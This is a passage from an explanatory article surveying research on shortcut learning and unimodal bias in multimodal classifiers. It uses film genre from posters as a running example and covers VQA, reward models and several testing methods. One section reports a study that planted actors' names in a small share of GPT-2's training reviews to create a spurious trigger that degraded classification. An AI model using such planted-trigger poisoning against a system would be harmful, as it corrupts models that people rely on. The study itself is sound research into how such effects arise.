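The easier cue is sometimes the task-relevant one. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat learning as a search for the shortest complete description of the data, which includes both a rule and the corrections for its mistakes. Suppose that describing the colour rule takes 100 bits and describing the plot rule takes 1,000. If the rules are 80% and 85% accurate, correcting their mistakes takes about 0.72 and 0.61 bits per film, so the plot rule gives the shorter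 total description only when there are more than about 8,000 films. In cases like this, more data favours the core cue. When the incidental cue is the more complicated one, less data can be better, because in a small dataset the incidental rule saves too few bits in corrections to make up for its longer description. On a partly artificial benchmark, Marty and colleagues found that neural networks adopted features in the same order as an ideal compressor.

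### How rare a shortcut can be

Even an uncommon cue can become a shortcut. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted actors' names in film reviews and trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify the reviews as positive or negative. The training data were short extracts from 24,862 reviews, in which one actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. For the test, they made three versions of each of about 10,000 reviews, with the original actor, the "good" actor and the "bad" actor.

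Planting actors' names in 72 training reviews, 0.3% of the total, sharply reduced the model's accuracy. With the original names in place, the model was right on 84.1% of positive reviews and 69.9% of negative ones. Putting the "bad" actor in the positive reviews reduced accuracy to 54.3%, and putting the "good" actor in the negative reviews reduced it to 33.4%, an average drop of 33 percentage points. When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, the model misclassified every review with the wrong actor. The effect was significant even at 0.1%, or roughly 25 reviews. At that frequency, an actor who appeared in the matching kind of review only 80% of the time still reduced accuracy by 4 points.

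Eshuijs and colleagues traced much of the effect to a few attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between words. These heads, in the model's last layers, responded to the name and pushed the output towards a label. Switching them off reduced the average drop from 30 points to 6.

These results can be reconciled with the idea that frequent features hinder the learning of rare ones. A name is very easy to detect, and the model's modest accuracy on ordinary reviews left plenty of error for the name to reduce. A rare cue might have less effect in a dataset where the core cues already explain almost everything.

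### Ignoring a modality and using it badly

Unimodal bias means deciding mainly from one modality where the task calls for several. It is easy to confuse with reliance on incidental cues, partly because the same training process can produce both. They are different failures, as film classifiers illustrate:

| | Core cues | Incidental cues |
|---|---|---|
| **One modality** | Uses the events of the plot and ignores the poster | Uses the darkness of the poster and ignores the plot |
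| **Several modalities** | Combines a haunting in the plot with a ghost on the poster | Combines the director's name in the text with a dark poster |

Researchers complain both that film-genre classifiers rely on poster colour and that they ignore the poster. Monter-Aldana, López-Monroy and Sánchez-Vega (2023), who work with MM-IMDb and another film dataset in *Dynamic Regularization in UDA for Transformers in Multimodal Classification*, write that training gives more weight to the stronger modality, such as text, and disregards the weaker one, such as the image. If that is true of a particular classifier, poster colour can have little effect on its answers. The two complaints could still apply to different films or genres, and finding out requires testing which modality a model uses.

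A model that uses several modalities can still rely on shortcuts, as the bottom right of the table shows. Using only one modality is not always a mistake. If the plot summary is enough to identify the genre, a model that ignores the poster gets the right answer for a good reason, though it may do badly when the summary is missing or vague.

### Competition between modalities

Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019), in *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, found that the best single-modality network often classified videos more accurately than the multimodal one, even though the multimodal network could in principle match it by ignoring the extra inputs. They identified two causes. Multimodal networks overfit more easily because they have greater capacity, and different modalities overfit and generalise at different rates, so a single training schedule doesn't suit them all.

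Later work focused more on the easier modality. *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) describes how a network that combines modalities into one representation trains them all on the same error. The network learns mostly from the modality that reduces this error fastest, and the others receive weak updates. The mechanism is the same as in the two-cue calculation, with whole modalities in place of colour and plot.

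*Modality Competition* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) shows that chance can also decide which modality a network learns. It analyses a late-fusion network that uses a separate encoder to turn each modality's raw input into features, then adds the results together. The encoders start with random weights, so one happens to respond slightly more strongly to the feature that identifies a given class. Early in training, each response grows at a rate that depends on its current size raised to a power of two or more, so a small lead widens. Suppose the text response starts at 0.011, the image response starts at 0.010, and each grows at a rate equal to its square. When the text response reaches 1, the image response is only about 0.1.

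Once the leading modality accounts for the training examples, the error shrinks and the other modality's encoder stays close to its initial weights. Huang and colleagues prove that it stays there until training has nearly converged. Modalities compete separately for each class, so a network could learn to use text for comedies and images for animated films. It is more likely to learn the modality with the stronger signal, but it sometimes learns one with a much weaker signal instead.

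The network makes errors on examples where the winning modality is uninformative. Suppose that plots are uninformative for 10% of films and posters for 30%, and that the plot wins for 80% of the genres and the poster for the other 20%. The network's error rate is then about 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%, which is worse than the 10% that a plot-only network would achieve. These percentages are illustrative, but the theorem also gives the error as an average of the single-modality errors, weighted by each modality's chance of winning.

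To test the theory, Huang and colleagues trained networks to classify about 600,000 products from a photograph and a title. The best single-modality network again beat the joint one. They then tested each of the joint network's encoders alone, with a new final layer, and both did worse than encoders trained separately. The joint network's image encoder had zero accuracy on some classes, such as "fabric" and "business", that an image-only network could recognise.

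This is good evidence that joint training can leave a usable modality unlearned, but it comes from a single private dataset, and the analysis does not cover separately pretrained encoders. Huang and colleagues suggest that pretraining helps because each encoder has already learned good features. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) used stereo and multi-view images in its experiments, so no source was easier or more informative than another, but what happened early in training still affected whether the network learned to combine them. The paper warns that separately pretrained encoders will miss information that exists only in the combination. Both views could be right, since an encoder may learn its own modality well and still lack the features needed to relate it to another.

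*Understanding and Overcoming Cross-modal Fusion Bias in Multimodal Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports a similar effect in systems that look for defects using colour and depth images. One kind of image suppressed the other during joint training, even though the suppressed kind worked well alone. Blurring the images early in training did damage that longer training could not repair.

Unequal influence between modalities is a fault only if the neglected modality could add useful information. *PDMP* (2026) reports that strengthening the weaker modality often makes performance worse, and proposes letting the modality that performs best on its own lead the training.

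### Visual question answering

Researchers have studied unimodal bias most closely in visual question answering (VQA), where a model answers a written question about a photograph. Many questions have a likely answer that can be guessed without the photograph, such as "blue" for the colour of the sky. Researchers call these expectations about answers language priors. On VQA v2, the most popular dataset, a model given only the question answers 44.1% correctly.

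In 2018 Agrawal and colleagues introduced VQA-CP, which re-splits existing VQA datasets so that the usual answers to each type of question differ between training and test. The widely used UpDown model scores 63.5% on VQA v2 but 39.7% on the corresponding version of VQA-CP. VQA-CP became the standard test for methods meant to reduce language priors, but it detects only shortcuts based on the type of question.

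Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) looked for shortcuts that involve the picture as well as the question in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*. They reduced each training example in VQA v2 to the words in the question, the objects a detector found in the photograph, and the answer. An algorithm then searched for combinations of words and objects that often occur with a particular answer. They kept rules that applied to at least about 8 training examples and gave the right answer at least 30% of the time. One such rule answers "tennis" whenever the question contains "what" and "sport" and the photograph contains a racket. It was right for 98% of the 667 training examples it applied to and 99% of 291 validation examples. It fails when someone asks which sport the field in the background is for and the answer is soccer.

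The search produced about 1.12 million rules. About 50,000 used only words, 77,000 used only objects, and about a million, or roughly 90%, used both. That 90% doesn't measure how much models depend on multimodal shortcuts, because words and objects can combine in many ways and the rules overlap heavily. The most reliable rule for an example combined words and objects in 91.8% of cases, which is a more informative figure.

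To find out whether models use such rules, Dancette and colleagues divided the validation set into 147,681 "easy" examples, for which at least one rule gives the right answer, and 63,298 counterexamples, for which every matching rule is wrong. The accuracy of four models on each part was:

| Model | Easy examples | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 58.6% | 11.6% |
| Image only | 33.6% | 1.6% |
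| UpDown | 76.7% | 33.9% |
| VilBERT (pretrained on images with captions) | 80.5% | 39.2% |

Some of the drop may have other causes. For instance, the counterexamples have fewer "yes" and "no" answers and may be harder. The models' wrong answers are stronger evidence of shortcuts. For several rules, UpDown and ViLBERT gave the rule's answer every time, including when it was wrong. One rule answers "skateboarding" when the question contains "what", "this" and "sport" and the photograph shows a skateboard. Both models gave that answer on all 31 matching examples, including four counterexamples, while the question-only model never gave it. These numbers are small, and Dancette and colleagues selected the rules that best matched the models' answers, so the results show that such shortcuts occur but not how often.

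The test also showed how narrow VQA-CP was. Seven methods for reducing bias changed UpDown's accuracy on the counterexamples by between −1.7 and +0.5 points, although most of them had improved its score on VQA-CP by 5 to 20 points. Dancette and colleagues suspect that many of the methods had exploited the way VQA-CP reverses the usual answers.

### Text-only shortcuts in reward models

Unimodal shortcuts also occur in newer systems such as reward models, which score the answers of another AI model. Developers use the scores to train that model or choose among its answers. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, studied reward models for questions about images. They used three datasets, VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V, in which each example has an image, a question, two answers and a label for the better answer. They trained a separate model on each dataset and tested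 it on all three.

The models chose the better answer 91.4% of the time on average on test data from the dataset they were trained on. On the other two datasets, the average was 68.1%, where guessing would give 50%. The model trained on POVID scored 100.0% on its own test set but only 47.8% on one of the others.

Same-distribution accuracy fell by an average of only 2.8 points when Li and colleagues removed the images for the test, and by 1.2 points when they removed them from training as well. The text alone was therefore nearly sufficient in these datasets. In POVID, this seems to be because its creators made the bad answers by inserting false details into good ones. These details are often irrelevant to the question, so a model can learn to reject answers with irrelevant details without checking the image.

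Length is another possible shortcut. The better answer is the longer one in 31.5% of POVID's training examples but 67.8% of RLHF-V's, so a preference for short answers learned from the first dataset would usually be wrong on the second. Length can't be the whole explanation, because text-only models still did well on their own datasets after Li and colleagues balanced the lengths.

Li and colleagues tested whether the models with images were following the same textual patterns by splitting the unfamiliar test examples according to whether the matching text-only model got them right. The models with images were less accurate on the examples that the text-only model got wrong, by 39.5 points on average and by 14.2 to 57.5 points depending on the pair of datasets. Some of those examples may be difficult for any model. But when Li and colleagues gave more weight in training to examples on which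 a text-only model fails, average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, which suggests that the textual shortcuts were a large part of the problem.

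## How to test which cue a model uses

A text-only model can do well on questions about images, but that doesn't prove that a model with access to the images ignores them. Researchers often run together three claims about a cue, and each needs its own evidence. For poster colour, they are:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Colour predicts genre in the dataset | A classifier that receives only the colours beats guessing on held-out films |
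| The model's internal state contains colour | A small classifier can recover the colour from that state |
| The model's answers depend on colour | The answers change when the colour changes and nothing else does |

Poster colour can predict genre in a dataset even if a given model has not learned that cue, and a model can encode colour without using it. A model relies on colour only if it uses colour to make its predictions.

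### Whether a cue predicts the label

The simplest test is to train a model on one modality or cue and compare its accuracy on held-out examples with that of always giving the most common label. *Perceptual Score* (Gat, Schwartz and Schwing, 2021) did this for SocialIQ, a benchmark in which a model judges whether a proposed answer to a question about a video is right. Always giving the more common verdict scores 57.1%. The benchmark's baseline model scored 64.8% with all the inputs, but a classifier that saw only the proposed answer scored 68.7%. Correct answers tended to be cheerful and incorrect ones gloomy, so an off-the-shelf sentiment tool with no training on SocialIQ scored 66.7%.

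This kind of test describes the dataset, so it can show that a model could benefit from following sentiment, but not that the baseline model did. It also misses patterns that depend on both modalities, such as the tennis-racket rule in visual question answering.

Benchmark designers often run a "blind" test as well, in which a finished multimodal model answers the questions without the images. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, object that a blind test shows what a model can already answer, but not what it could learn from the benchmark's own regularities. They propose that designers look for those regularities before release:

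1. Split the test questions at random into five parts.
2. Train a language model on the text and correct answers of four parts, without any images.
3. Score it on the fifth part. For a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability the model gives to the correct option. For a numerical question, it depends on how close the answer is.
4. Repeat until each part has been the held-out one.

Every question then has a score from a model that never trained on it, and a high score marks the question as probably answerable without looking. Subtracting the same model's average score before training separates what it learned from the test set from what it already knew. Brown and colleagues used Qwen2-7B, a small language model, on five benchmarks:

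| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain (from unrounded scores) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (spatial questions about indoor videos) | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench (visual questions, such as which object is closer) | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar (selected to require vision) | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME (general video questions) | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU (specialist knowledge) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

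VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, the two benchmarks with large gains, use questions generated from templates. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2". In CV-Bench questions that ask whether books or another object is closer to the camera, the books are closer in 60 of 64 cases. On MMMU the model learned almost nothing, although GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images. GPT-4o was probably drawing on general knowledge, which is a separate problem that needs its own fix.

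A blind test alone would have missed some of this. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored about the same on MMStar (24.2) and the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench (25.5), but training added 5.4 points to its MMStar score and 13.6 to its VSI-Bench score.

A model can learn such patterns without access to the test set, because training data from the same templates contains them too. Brown and colleagues trained the video model LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 new questions in the style of VSI-Bench. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them.

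They then released a repaired version, VSI-Bench-Debiased, using hand-written filters to remove 2,768 of the 5,130 questions. The trained video model's score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with it, widening the gap from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4, so the choice of questions mattered. An automated method, which repeatedly removed the most predictable questions and rescored the rest, widened the gap less, to between 14.1 and 14.7 points.

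The repair is partial, because training on the 10,000 questions still raises the blind score on the new version by 11.7 points. The filters also changed what the benchmark measures, since they removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. A text-only audit can't detect shortcuts in the images. To check whether poster colour predicts the answers in a film benchmark, its designers would have to run the same procedure with the colours as the only input.

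### Whether the model registers the cue

A probe is a small classifier trained to recover some property from a network's internal state. If a probe can tell dark posters from light ones from a genre model's internal state alone, that state contains information about darkness. In the survey *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) warns that such a result is a correlation and doesn't show whether the model uses the property to make its predictions.

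Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, show how much causality and decodability can differ. They trained a vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid, and it reached 100% accuracy. This kind of network divides an image into patches and keeps an internal state for each one. They then used activation patching on pairs of images that differed by one object, copying the state of a single patch from the model's run on one image into its run on the other.

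In the middle layers, a probe could not accurately predict the total count from the patches containing objects. Yet copying one of these patches from an image with two objects into an image with one object changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though the copied object was present in both. In the final layers, the probe was over 90% accurate, but copying the patches no longer affected the answer, so relying on the probe alone would have led to the wrong layers.

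Other methods alter the information that the probe finds. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) erases a property from the model's internal state and checks whether the output changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, contrasts this with activation patching, which tests whether inserting the information is enough to change the answer.

Such experiments need a baseline, since damaging any part of a network may change some answers. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), switching off a language model's internal features that the probe shared with the model changed up to 27% of outputs. Switching off the same number of features that only the probe used changed 6%, compared with a baseline of 1% for the same number of random features.

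### Shuffling one modality

Gat and colleagues' perceptual score tests whether a trained model depends on a modality. To apply it to posters, keep each film's plot and genre label, give it the poster of a randomly chosen film from the test set, and see how much accuracy falls:

perceptual score = (A − A_shuffled) / Z

Here A is the ordinary accuracy and A_shuffled is the average accuracy over several random swaps. Z puts the scores on a common scale. To compare different tasks, Gat and colleagues set Z to 1 minus the accuracy of always giving the most common label. To compare models on the same task, they set Z to the model's own accuracy.

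The score exposed a problem with CSS, then the most accurate of the methods tested on VQA-CP, a dataset that reverses the usual answers between training and test. CSS answered 83.1% of yes/no questions correctly, and shuffling the images lowered that by only 0.6 points. CSS adds altered examples to the training data, which also changes how often each answer occurs. For questions beginning with "has", for instance, "yes" was never the right answer in the original training data but usually was in the test. The added examples raised the share of "yes" answers in training to half.

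To test why CSS succeeded, Gat and colleagues trained an older method with the new balance of answers but the original images and questions. Its overall accuracy rose from 52.2% to 57.5%, against 57.9% for CSS. CSS's progress on VQA-CP, at least, seems to have come from exploiting the benchmark's reversed answers.

Shuffling also has limitations. It creates pairs that the model would rarely see, such as a slasher plot with a cartoon poster, and some of the errors may occur because the pair is unusual. *SHAPE* (2022) adds that swaps within a class can raise accuracy while swaps between classes lower it. For example, a model may be more likely to classify a horror film with an uninformative poster correctly if it is given another horror film's poster, and less likely if it is given a comedy's. If 60 correct answers become wrong and 60 wrong ones become correct, the net change in accuracy is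 zero although 120 answers changed. *SHAPE* therefore scores the two kinds of swap separately, and counting the changed answers would also help.

### Removing the interaction between modalities

A model can depend on both modalities without relating one to the other. It might add up points for a scary plot and points for a scary poster, as two separate classifiers could. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, designed a test for this, called empirical multimodally-additive function projection, or EMAP. It replaces a model's outputs with the closest ones that such a sum could produce:

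EMAP(tᵢ, vᵢ) = average of f(tᵢ, v) over all images + average of f(t, vᵢ) over all texts − overall average

where f(t, v) is the model's raw score for text t with image v. Their worked example has three texts and three images, with the real pairs on the diagonal. A positive score means "yes" and a negative one "no".

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Text 1** | −1.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.40 |
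| **Text 2** | 0.8 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1.63 |
| **Text 3** | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.57 |
| **Average** | 0.20 | 1.07 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

For the first real pair, EMAP gives −0.40 + 0.20 − 0.60 = −0.8 instead of −1.3. For the other two, it gives 2.1 instead of 3.0 and 0.5 instead of 0.7. All three signs stay the same, so the interaction made no difference to the answers on these examples.

On the balanced question-answering dataset VQA v2, EMAP cut the accuracy of LXMERT, a pretrained model, from 70.3% to 40.5%, as expected when questions make sense only with their pictures. Hessel and Lee then tried seven tasks on social media posts that had not been balanced this way. On six of them, removing the interaction between text and image had almost no effect on performance. In one sentiment task, a model capable of interactions scored 80.9% and its EMAP version scored 80.7%, so comparing the model only with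 a simple additive one, which scored 76.1%, would have overstated the role of interactions.

The method requires scoring every text with every image, or about 61 million combinations for the 7,799 test films in MM-IMDb. Hessel and Lee suggest random samples of around 500 examples when the full set takes too much compute.

EMAP wasn't designed to detect shortcuts and detects them poorly. An additive model may be using good evidence. Of the 16 possible rules for combining one yes/no cue from each modality, 14 are additive in this sense, including "horror if either the plot or the poster has a ghost". An interactive model may still be using a shortcut, such as the tennis-racket rule.

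### Changing one cue

Shuffling replaces everything on a poster at once. A counterfactual edit changes one cue, such as colour, and leaves the figures, objects and lettering as they were. Its simplest measure is the flip rate:

flip rate = examples whose answer changes after the edit / all examples

The average change in the model's probabilities is a more sensitive measure. Changing the cue is the most direct test of reliance, since Chung and colleagues' gradient-based measure and a model's own report of what it used both leave the cue unchanged.

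This example compares the two methods using invented numbers. A model uses plots and posters to sort 1,000 test films, half horror and half comedy. The experimenters first shuffle the posters among the films. They then return each poster to its film and recolour it, giving dark posters a light palette and light posters a dark one.

| Posters | Correct answers | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers put right |
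|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 880 | – | – |
| Shuffled | 820 | 100 | 40 |
| Recoloured | 878 | 5 | 3 |

Shuffling the posters lowers accuracy by six percentage points. The perceptual score is 0.06/0.5 = 12% on the scale for comparing tasks and 0.06/0.88 = 6.8% on the scale for comparing models. The model clearly depends on the posters. Someone who already knew that dark posters are associated with horror in this dataset might conclude that the model depends on poster colour.

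Recolouring rules out the palette as the main explanation. It changed 8 answers, while shuffling the posters changed 140. If the model used only whether a poster was dark or light, shuffling could change no more answers than recolouring did, because a new poster would matter only if it had the other palette. The model must be using something else on the posters, but neither test shows whether that is a ghost, the style of the lettering or a familiar actor's face.

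The model may still use colour. Recolouring might lower its confidence without changing its answers. Colour might also decide the answer when the plot summary is vague or missing, and a test set with full summaries would contain few such cases. The experimenters could check this by recolouring the posters again with the plots removed. The result also does not test the other two claims, so colour may still predict genre in the dataset and a probe may still find it inside the model.

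A recolouring test may also miss a model's reliance on colour because the edit is too weak. If the edit changed the posters' hues but not their brightness, a model that relied on brightness would still pass. Training a second model on only the posters' colours and applying the same edit to it can check for this. If the second model's answers don't flip, the first model's pass isn't evidence that it ignores colour. The edit can also change a model's answers for reasons other than colour, for instance by making the title unreadable. An edit of similar strength that keeps the palette, such as a slight blur, gives a baseline.

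### Setting cues against each other

A cue-conflict test gives a model an input in which two cues point to different answers and records which one the model gives. Experimental psychologists used the method before it became widely known in machine learning through pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Networks trained on ImageNet tended to classify these pictures by texture.

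Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, built seven such conflicts for vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. One has the name of an object printed across a photograph of a different object. The model picks from 16 options, and its bias towards a cue c is

Bias_c = answers that match cue c / answers that match any of the conflicting cues

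Every class appears equally often in every cue, so a bias toward one answer can't be mistaken for a preference for one cue. Each two-way conflict has 1,680 images, 7 for each of the 16 × 15 ordered pairs of classes.

When asked a neutral question, people chose the object over the printed word 67.5% of the time. Gemma-4-12B did so 93.4% of the time and InternVL3.5-8B 56.7%, while Qwen3.5 models of different sizes ranged from 29.4% to 96.5%. When instructed to go by the text, Gemma-4-12B chose the word 98.7% of the time, so it could read the word even though it usually preferred the object under the neutral question.

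The bias figure counts only final answers, so a model that narrowly prefers the object every time gets the same 100% as one that is certain. Gavrikov and colleagues therefore also measure how evenly the model divides its probability between the cues. With two cues, this measure is twice the smaller share, so a 60/40 split scores 0.8 and a 99/1 split scores 0.02.

Some of these conflict tests are narrower than their names suggest. In the "foreground versus background" test, one photograph partly covers another on a white page, which is quite unlike a person standing in front of a scene. The colour test puts the brightness patterns of three photographs into the red, green and blue channels of one image and measures which channel's object the model recognises. A model could favour the green channel even if a film poster's brightness had no effect on its predictions. More generally, a conflict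 test shows which cue determines the model's answer when two cues disagree, but not how much the other cue contributes when they agree.

### Scoring the worst group

Speaker-independent splits apply the idea of a shifted test to identity by keeping each person out of either the training or the test set, and some benchmarks apply it to incidental cues in vision-language models. When a dataset records the cue for each example, there is a cheaper way to get much of the same information. Divide the ordinary test set into groups by label and cue, such as horror films with light posters, and report the lowest accuracy:

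worst-group accuracy = the minimum, over all groups, of correct answers / examples in the group

In the earlier film example, a majority vote of plot, colour and title was 88.3% accurate on the ordinary test, compared with 85% for the plot rule. For horror films with dark posters, the vote is 95.5% accurate because it fails only when plot and title are both wrong. For horror films with light posters, plot and title both have to be right, so accuracy drops to 0.85 × 0.7 = 59.5%. The plot rule scores 85% in every group, so it ranks above the vote when the same test films are scored by worst-group accuracy.

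Comparing accuracy across groups works only for cues that someone thought to record. It is also unreliable when groups are small. In a group of 20 films, one film changes accuracy by five percentage points, and the lowest score among many small groups will be low partly by chance. Something other than the cue may also cause a low score. For example, horror films with light posters might include more horror-comedies, which would be hard to classify from the plot alone.

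### Explanation methods and a known shortcut

Explanation methods are meant to show what a model used without this work, often by highlighting parts of the input. They are hard to check because nobody knows for certain what a model trained on real data is doing. Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026), in *GridVQA-X*, avoided this problem by deliberately building a shortcut into a model.

One experiment used images of grids of coloured shapes, with questions such as how many red squares are to the left of the blue circle, to train the same architecture on two datasets. In the first dataset, some red squares are not to the left of the blue circle, so the model has to use position to answer correctly. In the second, all the red squares are to the left of the blue circle whenever that question is asked, so the model can get the right answer by counting every red square in the image.

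The model trained on the second dataset scored 100% on data of the same kind, but 49% on the first dataset, where the shortcut fails. Its accuracy there ranged from 100% on questions that only required finding or counting one kind of object anywhere in the grid to 0% on some questions about counting objects in a particular position in crowded grids. The other model scored between 98% and 100% on every type of question.

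None of the five explanation methods that Belsare and colleagues report on reliably told the two models apart. Three of them produce heatmaps, which the experimenters scored by how much of the highlighting fell on the objects that matter to the question:

- MultiViz scored about 0.44 for both models.
- DIME spread its highlighting so widely that some of it landed on the right objects whichever model it was explaining.
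- MultiSHAP scored higher for the shortcut model (0.69) than for the sound one (0.62).

The other two, EMAP and InterSHAP, each give a single figure for how much the modalities interact. For the sound model, the EMAP figure fell from 0.82 to 0.67 and the InterSHAP figure fell from 0.92 to 0.63 as the number of reference objects in the questions rose from one to three. Belsare and colleagues had expected both figures to rise.

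Belsare and colleagues are too harsh in calling EMAP's result a hallucination. EMAP attributed about 60% of the shortcut model's predictive power to interaction between text and image, and counting red squares does require such interaction, because the model has to match the words "red square" to objects in the picture. EMAP correctly detected an interaction, but it can't distinguish good interactions from bad ones. MultiSHAP's high score for the shortcut model is also partly justified, because the red squares are among the relevant objects and the model does use them. However, the model ignores where the squares are, and a heatmap that highlights them looks much the same whether or not the model uses their position. Adding a few extra red squares on the wrong side of the circle did expose the shortcut.

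## Poster colour and movie genre

Film posters, unlike grids of coloured shapes, come with no record of which cues go with which label. Researchers therefore have to measure how well colour predicts genre before testing whether a model relies on it. They have studied the predictive value of colour a fair amount, but there is much less evidence on whether models rely on it.

### How well colour predicts genre

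*A Multimodal Approach for Multi-Label Movie Genre Classification* (Mangolin, Silla and colleagues, 2020) tested colour on its own as part of a much larger comparison. Mangolin and colleagues gathered 10,594 films from The Movie Database, each with a poster, a synopsis, subtitles and a trailer. Each film has an average of 2.4 genre labels out of a possible 18. They trained separate classifiers on 22 kinds of features, using four-fifths of the films for training and the rest for testing, and averaged the results over five such splits.

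Three kinds of features came from the poster:

- **Colour.** A histogram counts the pixels at each of 256 levels of red, green and blue, which makes 768 numbers.
- **Texture.** After converting the poster to greyscale, a program records which of eight neighbouring points are brighter than each pixel, and counts the resulting patterns.
- **Deep features.** Inception-v3, an image network with earlier training on ImageNet, turns the whole poster into 2,048 numbers.

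Mangolin and colleagues report the F-score and the area under the precision-recall curve. A classifier that assigns a genre only when it is very confident tends to have high precision and low recall, and lowering the threshold trades one for the other. The area summarises performance over all thresholds, and a perfect classifier has an area of 1. These are the best results for each input, which sometimes come from different classifiers:

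| Input | F-score | Area under curve |
|---|---|---|
| Poster, colour only | 0.276 | 0.304 |
| Poster, greyscale texture only | 0.275 | 0.385 |
| Poster, deep features | 0.409 | 0.391 |
| Synopsis | 0.488 | 0.678 |

Mangolin and colleagues give no chance level, and the appropriate one depends on how the scores combine the genres. If every genre counts equally, a classifier that assigns all 18 genres to every film has an F-score of at most 0.24, and one that ranks films at random has an area of about 0.13. Colour beats both scores. If every label counts equally, common genres matter more. Drama applies to 5,122 of the films, so a classifier that assigns only "Drama" to every film has an F-score of 0.28, slightly above the best colour classifier. Ranking the genres by how common they are, without using the poster, gives an area of at least 0.20. Poster colour probably predicts genre, but these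 results suggest that it does so weakly.

The texture features contain no colour. They also leave out overall brightness, since darkening a whole poster doesn't change which pixels are brighter than their neighbours. Texture nevertheless matched colour on the F-score and had a clearly larger area under the curve. This advantage depends on the classifier: with a decision tree the two inputs were practically tied on both measures, and with a neural network colour had the higher F-score, 0.267 to 0.223. Still, colour is not the only simple cue on a poster. Lettering, fine detail and whether the image is drawn or photographed all affect texture, and a model with a good poster-only score could be relying on any of them.

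The histogram's score may also understate how well colour predicts genre. The histogram counts the three channels separately, so a poster that is half black and half white produces the same 768 numbers as one that is half red and half cyan. It also discards the position of every colour. A deep network can use both colour combinations and positions, but its lead over the histogram doesn't measure how much colour contributes, because the network can also use faces, objects and lettering.

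Film footage better supports the idea that horror is dark. *Movie Genre Classification by Language Augmentation and Shot Sampling* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) compared genres by brightness and by the balance of cold and warm colours. Horror was the darkest genre, while family and animated films tended to be brighter. Westerns had the warmest colours, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to deserts and blazing sun, and science fiction had the coldest. But their datasets consist of trailers and film clips, not posters, and a Western full of yellow desert could have a poster with a black silhouette on a white background.

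Genres can also differ reliably in their averages even when individual films overlap a great deal. Suppose the brightness of films in two equally common genres follows two bell curves with centres half a standard deviation apart. The best brightness threshold would classify only 60% of the films correctly, however precisely we measured the averages. The trailer results of Mangolin and colleagues are consistent with this. Using the colours of 555 frames from each trailer, they reached an F-score of 0.318 and an area of 0.299, similar to their results from the colours of a single poster.

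Whole posters carry much more information than their colour histograms. *Demystifying Visual Features of Movie Posters for Multi-Label Genre Identification* (Nareti, Adak and Chattopadhyay, 2023) trained networks on posters alone, using 13,882 posters of 4,464 films in 13 genres. The best F-score, averaged over genres, was 56.4%, whereas assigning every genre to every poster would score about 34%.

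Some of that margin may come from recognising films. The collection has about three posters per film, and Nareti and colleagues describe dividing the posters, not the films, into training and test sets. If posters for the same film ended up in both sets, a model could match the lead actor's face or the title lettering and copy the genres, which would be leakage and have little to do with colour.

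### Plot, poster and both

The original MM-IMDb experiments show how much a 2017 model could gain from posters. Arevalo and colleagues report F-scores, averaged over the 23 genres, of 0.284 for the best poster-only model, 0.488 for the best plot-only model and 0.541 for their gated combination of poster and plot. Assigning every genre to every film would score about 0.18. The poster-only model used an image network pretrained on ImageNet. A network trained only on the MM-IMDb posters reached just 0.21, which they attribute to the dataset being too small for the complexity of posters.

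Adding the poster improved the scores for most genres, sometimes by more than either input alone would suggest. For Film-Noir, the plot-only model scored 0.02, the poster-only model 0.11 and the combined model 0.37. The poster seems to have hurt performance on Biography, where the plot-only model scored 0.40, the poster-only model 0.02 and the combined model 0.25. A misleading visual cue could have caused this drop, but so could noise from an uninformative input, and Biography is one of the smaller genres. The scores are good evidence that the combined model used the posters, but they don't show which property of the posters it relied on.

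### What FiLoRA measures

Chung and colleagues come closer to measuring reliance on a poster's appearance. Their method, FiLoRA, adapts an existing model so that written instructions control which kinds of evidence it uses. For MM-IMDb they worked mainly with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, and a small reconstructed subset of the dataset. They left the model's original weights W unchanged and added a trainable correction for each group of cues, such as semantic content, visual appearance or background:

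W′ = W + g₁ΔW₁ + g₂ΔW₂ + …

Each ΔW is a low-rank adapter (LoRA) with far fewer adjustable numbers than W. Each gate g is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much its adapter contributes. A small network computes the gates from the instruction alone, so an instruction to focus on the story should open the gates for semantic cues and close the ones for appearance, regardless of the film.

Chung and colleagues classify the cues as core or spurious. To teach the model what relying on spurious cues is like, they needed a second set of labels, and they trained the model as follows:

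1. They prompt a large vision-language model to guess each film's genre using only restricted cues. For MM-IMDb these are things like the poster's colour palette, typography and layout. They call the guesses proxy labels.
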